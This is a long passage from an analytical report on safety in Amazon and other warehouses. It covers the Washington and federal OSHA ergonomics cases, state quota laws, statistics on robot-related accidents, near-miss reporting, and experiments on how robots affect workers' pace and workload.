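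Pfeifer vacated all four citations. According to The Bulletin's *Amazon scores another victory in WA warehouse safety trial* (2024), the judge found that Amazon had a robust health and safety programme and that the department had been "unpersuasive" in linking high injury rates to specific jobs. Insurance Journal reports that Amazon summarised the ruling as finding that the state lacked sufficient evidence that the pace of work was hazardous.

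A warehouse's overall injury rate says little about any one job in it. Suppose that trailer unloading takes up 10% of the hours at Kent and causes 40 serious injuries per 100 workers, while every other job causes 7.2. The rate for the whole warehouse is then

0.1 × 40 + 0.9 × 7.2 ≈ 10.5

It would also be 10.5 if every job were equally dangerous. To tell these cases apart, the department would need both the injuries and the hours worked in each job. The log includes job titles, but the annual summary gives only the total hours for the site. The lifting calculations can't replace the missing data, because they estimate how risky a job should be, not how many people it injured. A judge could accept all the experts' measurements and still find that the department hadn't connected them to the injuries.

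In September 2024 the department asked the full board to review the ruling, arguing that none of its earlier prosecutions had involved nearly as many injuries. The board refused in October without giving detailed reasons. The department said it would appeal to superior court, which would retry the case on the record from the 2023 hearing, so neither side could add a new study. More than two years later, no decision from that court appears to be public. The case is missing from the Washington Board of Industrial Insurance Appeals' *2024 significant decisions*. Under the board's guidance, lawyers shouldn't cite a decision as significant unless the board has identified it as one.

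Amazon goes further than the result requires when it says the ruling reinforced the fact that its jobs are safe. A judge who thinks it 45% likely that a pace is hazardous has to dismiss the citation, just like a judge who thinks it 5% likely. Pfeifer's finding on the safety programme does favour Amazon, since it goes beyond a failure of proof, but a company can have a good programme and still expect people to work too fast. Even Amazon's Core AI team, which had far more data than the department, couldn't tell whether slower picking would prevent injuries.

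The dismissals also affect the department's other cases. In June 2023 it cited Amazon over delivery drivers in Sumner, whose van loading scored 2.24 and 3.1 on a version of the lifting index for varied loads. The drivers worked for contractors, but the department held Amazon responsible on the grounds that Amazon had created the hazard and the contractors couldn't fix it. In July it issued a second willful citation, with a fine of $85,800, over a Spokane warehouse whose workers had filed more than 400 compensation claims for MSDs in three years. Amazon objected that the department was using citations still under appeal as evidence of willfulness. That objection is stronger now that the board has dismissed those citations.

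### Federal citations that never reached trial

OSHA used the same general duty in its own cases. In summer 2022, after referrals from federal prosecutors in New York, it opened inspections at six Amazon sites and later at others. In January 2023, the U.S. Department of Labor announced the first ergonomic citations in *Federal safety inspections at three Amazon warehouse facilities find company exposed workers*. Doug Parker, who ran OSHA, described the work as "designed for speed but not safety".

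The U.S. Department of Labor (2023) cited a delivery station in New Windsor, New York, because employees lifted packages from carts onto a conveyor "at a high frequency" while bending and twisting. The agency listed fixes it considered feasible, including a machine to tip out whole carts, carts with adjustable platforms, job rotation and more breaks, but it gave no number of lifts per minute that would be safe. In a letter about a site in Aurora, Colorado, inspectors were more direct about the cause, writing that workers faced "immense pressure to meet pace of work and production quotas", The Spokesman-Review reports.

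OSHA eventually had cases at ten sites, with trials due in the first half of 2025, but it settled them all on December 18, 2024. The *Corporate-Wide Stipulation and Settlement Agreement* (2024) withdrew every citation but one and raised the fine on that one from $15,625 to $145,000. The Labor Department described this as over 90% of the total it had assessed for ergonomics, which is correct, since ten violations at $15,625 each come to $156,250. The remaining citation concerns televisions at a warehouse for bulky goods in Waukegan, Illinois, where OSHA alleged that Amazon hadn't properly followed its own policies on sliding heavy boxes, using pallet jacks and lifting in teams. OSHA made no claim about pace in that citation, and Amazon admitted no violation in the settlement.

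Amazon and the Labor Department described the withdrawals differently. Retail Dive quotes Amazon as saying that a citation over medical care at a New York site "lacked merit", and that OSHA's withdrawal was consistent with this. The Labor Department replied that it had withdrawn that citation because federal prosecutors were already investigating, among other things, whether Amazon had fraudulently hidden its true injury rates.

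In return, Amazon accepted company-wide duties that cover its robotic fulfilment centres as well as the other main types of site:

- Every site must have someone trained to lead on ergonomics, who prepares a risk assessment and updates it each year.
- Amazon's corporate ergonomists must assess jobs and test engineering fixes, and each site must adopt known fixes that are feasible and materially reduce the risk.
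- Amazon must train employees, provide ways to raise concerns anonymously, and meet OSHA twice a year to discuss MSD trends.
- OSHA may inspect the ten cited sites without a warrant to check compliance.

Many of these clauses require Amazon to "continue" something it was already doing. They cover repetitive work, among other hazards, but set no limit on the expected rate, no minimum rest between tasks and no rule on write-ups for slowness. The agreement also lists improvements Amazon had made at five of the cited sites, such as better step stools, scanner holsters and ergonomic mats. None of the five is a robotic fulfilment centre.

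The agreement also made it harder for OSHA to issue new citations. When the agency receives an ergonomic complaint about a covered site, it generally has to email Amazon first, and Amazon has two weeks to respond with its risk assessment and any planned fixes. If OSHA is satisfied that Amazon has dealt with the hazard, it won't inspect or cite the site. OSHA can skip the email and the wait if, for example, someone has gone to hospital or is in imminent danger. If Amazon is already testing a measure that would materially reduce the risk, OSHA has to show that a further measure is feasible and would reduce the risk more before it can issue a citation.

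The two-year term ends around December 18, 2026. Either side could ask for a third year but had to give notice at least 60 days beforehand, by mid-October. Neither appears to have announced an extension.

OSHA also launched a wider inspection programme for warehouses in 2023. Occupational Health & Safety's *OSHA Renews Warehouse Safety Emphasis Program and Expands Inspection Guidance* (2026) reports that the agency extended it in August for five years. Inspectors check forklifts, storage, exits, fire protection and heat as well as ergonomic risks. The programme gives them more chances to notice a dangerous pace of work, but it sets no new limit for them to enforce. If they notice an ergonomic hazard at a covered Amazon site while the settlement is in force, they generally have to use the email procedure for that part of the case.

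### State laws on quotas

Several states instead regulate the expected work rate itself. California's law took effect in 2022, New York passed one the same year, and Minnesota and Washington have followed. Since July 2024, large distribution centres in Washington have had to tell workers about any production quota and any change to it, according to Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Another Amazon fulfillment center cited for unsafe conditions*. The quota must allow time for meals, rest, using the toilet, and fetching tools and safety equipment.

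Inspectors can enforce these duties much more easily than a general duty, because they can compare a written quota with the length of a shift and don't need to prove that anyone was hurt. But a quota can allow for every break and still set a punishing pace between them. Suppose a picker works nine hours of a ten-hour shift with a quota of 400 items an hour. That adds up to 3,600 items, nearly twice the limit of 1,940 that Amazon's ergonomists recommended. Washington's law might cover such a case, since The Columbian reports that the department can act if a quota puts workers at risk. The department would then probably face the same problem of proof as in the trial.

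The department issued its first citations under the law in April 2025, fining a Safeway distribution centre in Auburn just over $26,000. Washington State Department of Labor & Industries' *Warehouse quota violations result in fines for Auburn distribution center* (2025) describes a site that often tracked toilet, meal and rest breaks to the minute to enforce strict, frequently changing quotas. California had already cited Amazon twice under its own law in May 2024.

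Amazon says it doesn't set quotas. If it judges workers against each other, there may be no fixed number to disclose, because the rate each worker needs depends on how fast the others are working. Amazon's claim may therefore be accurate, but its workers still don't get the information these laws are meant to provide. Whether such a system counts as a quota matters more than any fine, because if it doesn't, a company could avoid the law by ranking its workers.

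New York may soon have to decide how its laws apply to Amazon. On October 6, 2026, a coalition of labour and community groups asked the state to investigate the company, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). In early November the state's labour department opened an investigation into JFK8, a Staten Island warehouse with about 6,000 workers, according to *After Injuries, Amazon Union Members Win a State Investigation into Their Warehouse* (2026). The Open Society Foundations, which published that article, support the union's campaign at JFK8. Workers there say that Amazon has sidestepped or ignored two state laws, the 2022 act on warehouse quotas and the 2024 Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act. One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, was off work for nearly a year and a half with a locked finger after repeatedly grabbing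 items from a metal shelf. The investigation has not yet produced public findings.

No published study seems to have evaluated whether quota laws reduce injuries. Researchers could do so with OSHA's site-level data by comparing changes in injury rates at warehouses in states with and without such a law. The laws took effect in different years, which would help separate their effect from national trends. But Amazon was also changing its stations and its use of light duty during those years, so researchers would need to check whether it made these changes at the same pace in every state.

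## Robots that struck or crushed people, and the missing near misses

Washington State struggled to prove that Amazon's pace of work injured people, partly because a strain, unlike a collision, rarely has one identifiable moment. Records of robots hitting people show what happened to many of the victims, but they contain few warehouse cases, and none gives the number of hours people spent near robots.

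### Four counts of robot accidents

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Şener and Chen, 2024) identified 77 robot accidents in the Severe Injury Reports that employers sent to OSHA from 2015 to 2022. Stationary robots, such as factory arms, caused 54 of the accidents and 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures of the head and torso. Mobile robots caused the other 23 accidents and 27 injuries, mainly fractures of the legs and feet.

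*Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020* (Suresh, Konda and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a worker reached under an automated guided vehicle for a safety switch and the wheel ran over his hand. The paper recommends guards and collision-avoidance systems that can detect a single hand or foot. This is harder for a robot than detecting a standing person.

The 77 accidents do not include every severe one. According to OSHA's *2024 Annual Report*, the public data come from employers under federal OSHA, who employ about half of US workers. States that run their own programmes, such as Washington, are mostly missing, so the 77 could not include any injury at Amazon's Kent or DuPont warehouses. The data also leave out deaths.

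In *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, Layne (2023) counted 41 deaths, using a federal census that draws on death certificates, medical examiners' reports and news stories. Stationary robots were involved in 34 and mobile robots in seven. In 32 cases the robot hit or trapped the person while moving under its own power. An earlier federal count found 61 robot deaths in a shorter period, 1992 to 2015. The two counts probably define "robot" differently, since the census has no code for robots and Layne had to search its written descriptions for words such as "robot" and "driverless".

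The Ohio study found 1,076 robot-related claims over 20 years, and 85% involved a week or less off work. *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots* (Lee, Shin and Lim, 2021) covers 369 accidents in Korea from 2009 to 2019. In 52% of them the robot caught or crushed part of the worker's body, and in another 36% it collided with the worker. Hands and fingers were the most common site of injury (31%), followed by the head and face (24%).

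Few of these cases come from warehouses. Manufacturing accounts for 78% of the US deaths, 75% of the Ohio claims and 96% of the Korean accidents. Ohio's transportation, warehousing and utilities sector had four claims in 20 years, though some of the 58 claims in wholesale and retail may have come from distribution centres. The Ohio data also exclude most very large employers, which tend to insure themselves, so a company of Amazon's size would probably not appear in them. The cases closest to accidents with Amazon's pod-carrying robots are the 23 mobile robot accidents in the Severe Injury Reports.

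### Why collisions dominate these records

Contact with objects and equipment caused 57.9% of the Ohio claims and overexertion caused 20.6%, roughly the reverse of GAO's figures for general warehousing. This might suggest that robots mainly hurt people by hitting them.

Suresh and colleagues found their cases by searching descriptions of one to three sentences for words such as "robot", "cobot" and "AGV" (automated guided vehicle). A description of a crushed hand usually mentions the machine, but the search could miss strains like those in OSHA's logs, because their descriptions may not mention a robot and "pod" was not a search term.

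If descriptions mentioned the robot in, say, 90% of contact injuries and 20% of strains (both percentages are invented), the study's 623 contact claims would represent about 690 real ones, and its 222 overexertion claims about 1,110. With the 90% unchanged, strains would outnumber contact injuries as long as fewer than about a third of strain descriptions mentioned the robot. The 57.9% is therefore a poor estimate of how much of the harm from robots comes from contact. Even among the recorded claims, overexertion cost almost twice as much per case as contact, at $10,121 against $5,503.

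The study's abstract also reports that 75.7% of claims involved "robotic arms for collaborative applications", but most of these were probably ordinary industrial robots that someone was loading or tending, rather than modern robots designed to work beside people. The category covers shared tasks such as welding and material handling, and many of the claims date from the early 2000s, long before the 2012 and 2016 safety standards for collaborative arms mentioned in the study. In at least 202 of the 1,076 claims, the robot was not switched on.

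### Robots that start again

People seldom get hurt while a robot repeats its normal cycle and they do their normal job. In the Korean data, 43% of accidents happened during maintenance and 11% during installation or preparation. The other 46% happened during operation, but Lee and colleagues explain that the workers were usually doing something abnormal, such as removing a foreign object without stopping the machine properly. Of the 41 US deaths, 24 occurred during maintenance. The records describe the work in 17 of those cases, and in 12 of them the person was clearing a jam, cleaning a sensor or troubleshooting.

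A Finnish study of 25 severe accidents, cited in *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020), found that only about 20% happened during undisturbed automatic running. OSHA draws a similar conclusion from research in Sweden and Japan.

These shares understate how dangerous an hour of maintenance is, because people spend much less time on it than on routine work. If maintenance made up 5% of the time that people spent near these robots, an hour of it would be about 27 times as deadly as an hour of anything else:

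(0.585 ÷ 0.05) ÷ (0.415 ÷ 0.95) ≈ 27

In 2015, a person died in a robot accident at a water bottling company's warehouse in Washington State. *FACE Investigations Make Recommendations to Improve the Safety of New Types of Robots*, by Schoonover, Rappin and colleagues, describes the findings of a state programme that investigates deaths at work. The warehouse used driverless forklifts that navigate by laser. When a forklift's sensors detected something in its path, it sounded an alarm, stopped, and waited until the obstruction was gone. It then resumed by itself unless someone had pressed the emergency stop.

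A 45-year-old dock coordinator heard the alarm. Investigators believe a piece of plastic had torn off a pallet and stuck to the forks, and that he tried to pull it away without using the emergency stop. He was probably bending or kneeling under the raised forks, where the sensors could not detect him. Once the plastic was gone, the forklift started again and the forks came down on him.

Nothing in this account suggests a malfunction. The forklift resumed, as designed, because its path seemed clear. Schoonover and colleagues recommend that employers take steps such as training workers in the manufacturer's procedure and checking that they follow it. Those steps would help, but a forklift that stayed still until someone restarted it would have protected the worker even if he forgot the procedure.

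The Korean study attributes 237 of its 369 accidents directly to unsafe behaviour, including "access to dangerous places or parts". That category describes what the worker did but not why. If stopping a line properly takes ten minutes and a manager is counting output, people will be tempted to reach in while it runs. Pace can therefore contribute to collisions as well as strains, though none of these records include the pace workers were expected to keep. They do suggest asking how often any new robot gets stuck and needs help from a person.

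### The bear repellent at Robbinsville

The best-known robot accident at an Amazon warehouse involved no contact between a robot and a person. On December 5, 2018, a can of bear repellent, a strong pepper spray, discharged at the fulfilment centre in Robbinsville, New Jersey. Ambulances took 24 workers to five hospitals, and medics treated 30 more at the scene, according to *24 Amazon workers sent to hospital after robot accidentally unleashes bear spray* (Youn, 2018). One of the 24 was in critical condition, but all were expected to leave hospital within a day.

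The can seems to have fallen off a shelf and then been punctured by a machine. On the day of the accident, *Bear Repellent Discharge Sends 2 Dozen Amazon Employees to Hospital* (Morris, 2018) reported that the can had fallen. A township spokesman then told ABC News that, according to the official investigation, "an automated machine accidentally punctured" it. A Guardian article in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on accidents involving automated systems, cites local media for this sequence.

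The type of machine involved is less clear. A pod-carrying robot may have driven over the can, but this isn't in any official account, and the AI Incident Database lists the machine's level of autonomy as unclear. Associated Press (2018) reported that OSHA had opened an investigation that could take up to six months. The agency doesn't appear to have published the result.

In a similar accident three years earlier, in 2015, a robot ran over a can of bear repellent at an Amazon site in Haslet, Texas, according to fire department records cited in a Wired article in the AI Incident Database. Some accounts date the Robbinsville release to 2015, possibly by confusion with this one.

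The retail workers' union blamed Amazon's robots for putting people in "life-threatening danger". But this kind of accident can happen without a robot. A worker in Indiana told Wired that a can had burst at his warehouse earlier in 2018 because someone dropped it. Robots add another way for a fallen can to burst, and this may happen where nobody has noticed the can on the floor. To prevent the release, Amazon needed to keep pressurised cans from falling or use machines that could detect one on the floor. Sensors that detect people would not have prevented it.

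The accident sent 24 people to hospital but would barely show up in the Severe Injury Reports. Employers have to report a hospital case only if the hospital admits the worker as an inpatient for treatment, and most of the 24 went home the same day. The woman in critical condition probably qualified, but a search for "robot" would miss her case if her employer described it as exposure to pepper spray.

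### Accidents per what?

Turning any of these totals into a rate requires a measure of exposure:

accident rate = number of accidents ÷ amount of exposure

Exposure to robots could be measured by the number of machines, the hours they run, or the hours people spend within their reach. Two invented warehouses show how much the choice matters. Each has one robot injury a year and runs its robots 20 hours a day, every day. In the fenced warehouse, only ten technicians enter the robot area, each for an hour a day. In the open one, 100 people share the aisles with the robots for eight hours a day.

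| | Fenced warehouse | Open warehouse |
|---|---|---|
| Robots | 1,000 | 50 |
| Robot-hours a year | 7,300,000 | 365,000 |
| Hours people spend near robots a year | 3,650 | 292,000 |
| Injuries per million robot-hours | 0.14 | 2.7 |
| Injuries per million hours near robots | 274 | 3.4 |

The open warehouse is 20 times as dangerous as the fenced one per robot-hour, but the fenced one is 80 times as dangerous per hour that people spend near a robot. A firm could truthfully quote either comparison to reassure people. Someone deciding whether to let robots work outside the fence needs to know how many hours people spend near robots, and none of the four records includes that figure.

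The missing exposure data also make the trends hard to interpret. The US had 19 robot deaths in the 13 years to 2004 and 22 in the next 13. Worldwide, annual installations of industrial robots rose from about 50,000 to 400,000 between 1993 and 2017, so the risk per robot probably fell. How far it fell is uncertain, partly because the written descriptions became more detailed. That would have made the later deaths easier to find.

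In Ohio, robot claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that better safety standards may have helped. They acknowledge that they couldn't calculate rates because they lacked reliable employee numbers for all employers. Fewer factory workers, or fewer people filing claims, would also reduce the count. Lee and colleagues write that Korea has more than twice as many robot accidents as other OECD countries, but a country with more robots will have more accidents even if each robot is just as safe.

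OSHA publishes rates for severe injuries of all kinds, but these seem too low. Its 2024 rate is 6.7 per 100,000 full-time workers, based on 9,755 injuries. That implies about 146 million workers, roughly the whole US workforce, although the reports cover only about half of it. OSHA also counted a worker twice if an amputation led to a hospital admission. Dividing the 9,034 actual reports by 73 million workers gives about 12 per 100,000, nearly double the published rate. Even a corrected rate would be per worker across all jobs, not per hour spent near a robot.

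### What near misses could add

Serious accidents are rare enough that a dangerous new robot can go a long time without one. If an event never happens in a given number of hours, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about three divided by that number. If people work beside a new robot for 100,000 hours without a serious injury, the limit is 3 per 100,000 hours, or 6 per 100 full-time workers a year. Amazon's warehouses had 6.1 serious injuries per 100 workers from all causes in 2023, so a robot with this record could still be doubling the rate of serious injuries.

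Near misses happen more often than injuries, so they could reveal a problem sooner. But no US rule requires employers to report them, and OSHA removes cases from its public data on severe injuries that turn out not to meet the reporting criteria.

Companies hold some information about near misses. A mobile robot can log the time and place of each protective stop, when it halts because its scanner detects something too close. Workers also report hazards, for example through Amazon's Dragonfly system. But anyone using this information to measure safety would have to interpret it carefully.

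A protective stop may mean that the robot nearly hit someone, or only that a person walked past or some plastic wrap blew across the aisle. The number of stops also depends on the scanner's settings. If a manager shrinks the zone in which the scanner reacts, the robots will stop less often and come closer to people, so the log will look better even though the risk has grown. The log also omits the worst near misses, in which the scanner failed to detect the person. The dock coordinator in Washington was outside the sensors' range when the forks came down, so a worker who rolled clear in the same situation would have left only the original obstruction alarm in the log.

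Workers can report near misses, but the number of reports depends on how willing they are to make them. A site with many reports might be dangerous, or its managers might respond to reports, which encourages workers to make them. If a company rewarded sites for having few reports, the number would soon fall, whether or not the sites had become safer.

A field study could avoid some of these problems. Researchers could decide how close and how fast a robot must be for an encounter to count as a near miss, then film a sample of aisles and record how many hours people spent in them. They could then check how many of the encounters had triggered a protective stop or a worker's report, which would help them interpret the company's own counts.

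### The 300 to 1 rule

Safety trainers often assume a fixed ratio of near misses to injuries instead of measuring it. The best-known ratio comes from *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) by Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an insurance company. He wrote that out of 330 similar accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause a minor injury and one causes a major injury. In 1969 Frank Bird, who also worked for an insurer, published a version based on about 1.75 million accident reports from 297 companies. For each serious injury, it had 10 minor injuries, 30 accidents that damaged property and 600 near misses. The 600 came from interviews because the companies' reports did not cover near misses.

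Surgical robots are among the few robots with incident reports that can be compared with these ratios. Winfield and colleagues cite an analysis of reports to the US Food and Drug Administration from 2000 to 2013, which included 8,061 device malfunctions, 1,391 patient injuries and 144 deaths.

| | No injury | Lesser injuries | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heinrich | 300 | 29 | 1 major injury |
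| Bird | 630 | 10 | 1 serious injury |
| Surgical robots | 56 | 10 | 1 death |

The ratios differ because they describe different hazards and classify incidents differently. For example, a box that slips off a conveyor usually misses everyone, but an arm that closes on a hand usually injures it. Multiplying the 77 severe robot accidents by 300 would suggest 23,100 near misses in eight years, but nobody observed them, and the figure could be ten times too high or too low.

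The ratios also encourage managers to assume that cutting the small events will cut the large ones in proportion, which is true only if both have the same causes. Amazon could eliminate every collision between a foot and a robot's wheel without making it safer to clear a jam. The ratio also doesn't apply to musculoskeletal disorders, because a shoulder that wears out over several months has no near miss to count. The closest equivalent is early soreness, which workers often don't report.

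### What driverless cars report

Driverless cars raise the same problem of rare accidents, but more data on their exposure is public. In 2021 the US road safety regulator ordered companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems. The order doesn't require mileage, but California has required companies testing such cars to report their miles. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, also publishes the distance its cars have driven with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders can divide crashes by miles and compare the result with the crash rate of human drivers.

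Counting all crashes makes driverless cars look worse than they are, because the cars record every crash and human drivers don't report every minor one to the police. Driving is also safer on quiet suburban roads than in a city centre. Researchers can correct for these differences because they know how many miles the cars drove and where.

California also required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, the times when the software failed or a safety driver took over. Disengagements resemble near misses, and they show how near-miss counts can mislead. A cautious driver takes over more often than a careless one, and a company that tests in difficult traffic will have more disengagements than one that repeats an easy route. Disengagements were therefore a poor way to rank companies, though a company could learn a lot from its own.

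Warehouses could produce a similar record without much new equipment. The software that runs a robot fleet already assigns every trip, so it has the robot-hours. Scanners and door sensors could estimate how long people spend in the robots' area. A company could then publish injuries, protective stops and manual interventions per 1,000 of those hours, along with the scanner settings so that others could tell whether a change in the rates was real. Conventional warehouses would provide the human benchmark, as ordinary drivers do for self-driving cars, if the comparison covered strains as well as collisions.

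### Investigating robot accidents

Counting accidents doesn't show why they happened. Winfield and colleagues argue that robot accidents need the kind of investigation that air accidents have had since 1915, when the first national air accident agency opened. Their proposal is for social robots, by which they mean robots that work among the public, including care robots and driverless cars, but much of it would suit a warehouse.

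Under the proposal, investigators would ask what happened, why, and what would prevent it from happening again. They need data for this, so it also calls for a recorder for robots like the flight recorder on an aircraft. Investigators also need people to talk openly, so aviation rules keep safety investigations separate from assigning blame, and evidence from a major investigation can't be used to punish individuals or sue companies.

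Safety investigators also look into events that hurt nobody. Airlines and hospitals carry out hundreds or thousands of small investigations a year, for example when a badly written maintenance procedure leads to a rejected take-off. England's health service receives over 2 million incident reports a year, of which around 50,000 involve moderate or severe harm or death. Staff report this much partly because they can admit a mistake without expecting punishment. A warehouse worker who reached into a robot's path to save time, and whose managers track their speed, has less reason to be candid.

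The main objection to a permanent agency is its cost, since robot deaths are rare and it would handle only a handful of cases a year. Companies may also fear that a detailed public account would help injured workers' lawyers, even if a rule kept the investigators' findings out of court. A more modest option is to expand the programme that examined the forklift death. Schoonover and colleagues describe its investigations as voluntary and anonymous, and seven states take part in addition to the federal team. The programme concentrates on deaths, so it would also have to take on nonfatal accidents like Robbinsville, and it would need access to the robots' logs.

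At Robbinsville, the robots' logs and any video might have shown which machine punctured the can, how long the can had been on the floor and whether any sensor had detected it. An investigator could also have asked what Amazon changed after a robot ran over the same product in Texas. Eight years later, none of this information is public.

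## Experiments on how robots change people's pace, stress and attention

Unlike injury logs and accident reports, laboratory experiments can isolate a robot's effect on people. Most are small and last only minutes, and few involve warehouse work. *Trends in Robotics Research in Occupational Safety and Health* (Liang and Cheng, 2023) reviewed 137 papers published since 2012 and listed warehouse robots among the topics that need more research.

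*Unfulfilled* (Kowalski, 2025) traces concern about machine-paced work to research from 1952 on how conveyors reduced workers' autonomy. In 1979 Robert Karasek proposed that strain depends on the balance between a job's demands and the worker's control over how to meet them. By this account, a robot can increase strain by supplying work faster or by deciding when and in what order the person does it. Warehouse records don't separate these effects, because a goods-to-person system usually does both.

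### Keeping up with a robot

In *The effect of human autonomy and robot work pace on perceived workload*, a Dutch and Belgian team (van Dijk, Baltrusch and colleagues, 2023) tried to separate the effects of autonomy and pace. They had 20 adults fill boards with coloured tiles alongside a two-armed robot. The person filled one row of six slots and the robot filled the other, and facing tiles had to match. The person had to count the T-shaped marks on the back of each tile before placing it, which kept them slower than the robot.

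Each participant worked on ten boards in each of three conditions. In the first, the person chose the order and the robot copied it. In the second, the robot led and stayed one tile ahead, so the next colour was always ready. In the third, the robot led but didn't pick up its next tile until the person had placed theirs, which created a short wait. The arm moved at the same speed throughout, and every board had a fixed 90-second slot.

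Participants then rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. They gave lower ratings for mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort and frustration when they led than when the fast robot led. Slowing the robot lowered only the ratings for mental demand and time pressure. Participants worked fastest when they led, at 6.8 seconds a tile, compared with 7.5 with the fast robot and 8.5 with the slow one.

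When people led, coloured dots on the board told them which tile to use, but when the robot led they had to watch what it placed. Some of the extra mental demand may therefore have come from watching the robot rather than from not being in charge. Differences in rest are a less likely explanation. When people led, they finished each board about four seconds sooner than with the fast robot and so waited longer for the next one, but the slow robot left them the least spare time and still felt easier than the fast one.

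The statistical evidence is also weaker than the summary suggests. The researchers compared five workload ratings in two pairs of conditions, making ten comparisons, and counted any p-value below 0.05 as significant. A strict correction would lower the threshold to 0.005. Only the fall in mental demand when the person led would meet it, though both time-pressure results come close, at 0.007 and 0.008.

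The slow robot made the person wait briefly for the next task, as Amazon's abandoned pod-gapping pilot would have done on a larger scale. The wait added about a second per tile and seems to have relieved time pressure, which makes it more plausible that pickers would feel less rushed with a gap between pods. The experiment provides little evidence about their risk of shoulder injury, because placing sixty light tiles doesn't strain the shoulder.

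Participants also rated the physical demand higher with the fast robot than when they led, although they handled the same tiles. People who feel hurried may rate a job as physically harder when it isn't, which is a reason to be cautious about any survey that asks workers how strenuous their job is.

A faster robot couldn't raise output in van Dijk and colleagues' experiment because they fixed the time for each board, but it could in *Flow in human-robot collaboration*, which compared slow, fast and adaptive robots on an assembly task. People completed the most assemblies with the fast robot, fewer with the adaptive one and the fewest with the slow one. On a 20-point scale, their average rating of time pressure rose from 4.73 with the slow robot to 10.54 with the fast one, and their rating of physical demand rose from 4.59 to 6.84. With the adaptive robot, which adjusted its rate, time pressure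 was 6.08 and frustration was lowest.

Robots don't always speed people up. *Operators and their human–robot interdependencies* describes 15 operators who assembled keyboards by hand and then with a collaborative robot that they could pause. Productivity improved for only 16 of the 75 keyboards, and the number finished on time rose from 46 to 49. Being able to pause the robot gives a worker some protection, but much less control than deciding what happens next.

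### Copying a robot's speed

People may also change speed because they see a robot moving, even if it isn't supplying their work. Psychologists call this motor contagion. *More than just co-workers* (Vasalya, Ganesh and Kheddar, 2018) describes an experiment in which 42 people tapped back and forth between two circles half a metre apart while a humanoid robot did the same across the table. The researchers told them to work at a comfortable speed and ignore the robot, and played white noise through headphones so they couldn't hear it.

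In each trial, the participant worked alone for 10 seconds, worked with the robot for 20, and then watched it for 20. The robot's time per movement varied at random between trials, from about half a second to three seconds. The researchers measured how much each person's time per tap changed when the robot joined in, relative to how much slower or faster the robot was.

The participants' speed shifted with the robot's, but the position and spread of their taps did not. The effect was stronger in people with more experience of robots, so it may not be just a novelty effect that wears off. But the researchers no longer found the effect when they covered the robot's head and torso and left only the moving arm visible.

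That last result limits what the experiment can explain about existing warehouses. A pod-carrying robot has no head or torso and doesn't make the same movements as the picker. If pickers at pod stations speed up, it is probably because the next pod is waiting and someone is measuring their rate. Motor contagion is more likely to matter for humanoid robots that pick or pack next to people.

The evidence is also weaker than a sample of 42 suggests. After testing 35 people, the researchers had found a clear effect in two of five groups, a borderline effect in two and none in the other, so they recruited seven more. Adding participants after looking at the results makes a chance finding more likely. However, *Motor Contagion during Human-Human and Human-Robot Interaction* supports the basic effect, as it also found that people's movements got faster or slower with those of a humanoid they had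 watched.

The effect can also slow people down. *Understanding Entrainment in Human Groups (2024)* describes an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues in which the robot moved about a third more slowly than people did when paired with each other, and its human partners slowed down to stay in time with it. An employer could therefore use a robot to encourage a gentler pace, though a worker with a quota to meet would have a reason to resist.

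### Leading a vehicle or following it

In some warehouses, a picker walks the aisles with a vehicle that carries the goods. The vehicle either leads the picker from shelf to shelf or follows behind. In *The impact of working with an automated guided vehicle on boredom*, Hosseini, Le Blanc and colleagues (2024) compared the two arrangements with 352 Dutch students training for logistics jobs. Each student picked household and office goods in a small experimental warehouse with four aisles and 162 storage locations.

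The researchers randomly assigned 88 students to each of four groups. Two groups followed the vehicle and two walked ahead of it. In each pair, one group had 77 products to pick and the other had 231. The vehicle covered the same route at the same speed for everyone. A pick counted as correct only if the student took the right product in the right quantity.

| Group | Correct picks | Skipped picks | Boredom (1 to 5) |
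|---|---|---|---|
| Following, 77 products | 91.5% | 3.5% | 2.55 |
| Following, 231 products | 81.3% | 11.9% | 2.17 |
| Leading, 77 products | 93.1% | 1.6% | 1.88 |
| Leading, 231 products | 92.5% | 1.2% | 1.89 |

Tripling the number of products lowered the followers' accuracy by ten percentage points but barely lowered the leaders'. Most of the followers' extra errors were picks they missed entirely. But the leaders also took the wrong quantity more often when they had more to pick (3.3% against 2.0%).

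Hosseini and colleagues attribute the difference to autonomy, but the groups also had different screens. Leaders wore a phone on their forearm that showed the next order in advance. Followers read their orders from a tablet on the back of the vehicle, without a preview. Being able to plan ahead may have mattered more than who walked in front, and the researchers could have tested this by giving the followers phones too. The vehicle can't have left anyone behind, because it set off only after the student had confirmed the previous pick.

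An earlier and much smaller experiment by Pasparakis, de Vries and de Koster, now published as *In control or under control? (2026)*, found the opposite for accuracy. According to Hosseini and colleagues, people who led the robot were 8.3% more productive, but people who followed it made 0.66 fewer errors per 20 minutes. Hosseini and colleagues describe the two studies as complementary, but the accuracy results conflict, possibly because of differences in the screens or the number of products. The results on how the work feels are more consistent, since the students who led also reported a lower workload and less boredom.

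Neither result shows what a faster vehicle would do. Safety constraints kept Hosseini and colleagues from varying its speed as they had wanted, and they didn't record how long each student took. The high workload was also unlike a normal shift. Sessions lasted 9 to 13 minutes, so 231 products is more than 1,000 an hour, several times what Amazon's pickers handle. Students could reach that rate because an order for three pens counted as three products.

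Koreis and Klumpp (2026), in *Side by Side or “Get Out of My Way!”*, analysed field data on 490,398 picks at a German retailer's warehouse in 2023, where some pickers steered their own trucks and others had a vehicle that followed them. Pickers lose time when they get in each other's way. The vehicles that followed pickers reduced this delay by 3.4% when two people needed the same shelf location, and by 2.1% when they were in the same aisle. These gains are small, and the records don't include injuries or fatigue, so they can't show whether the time saved came with more reaching.

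### When robots don't raise the expected rate

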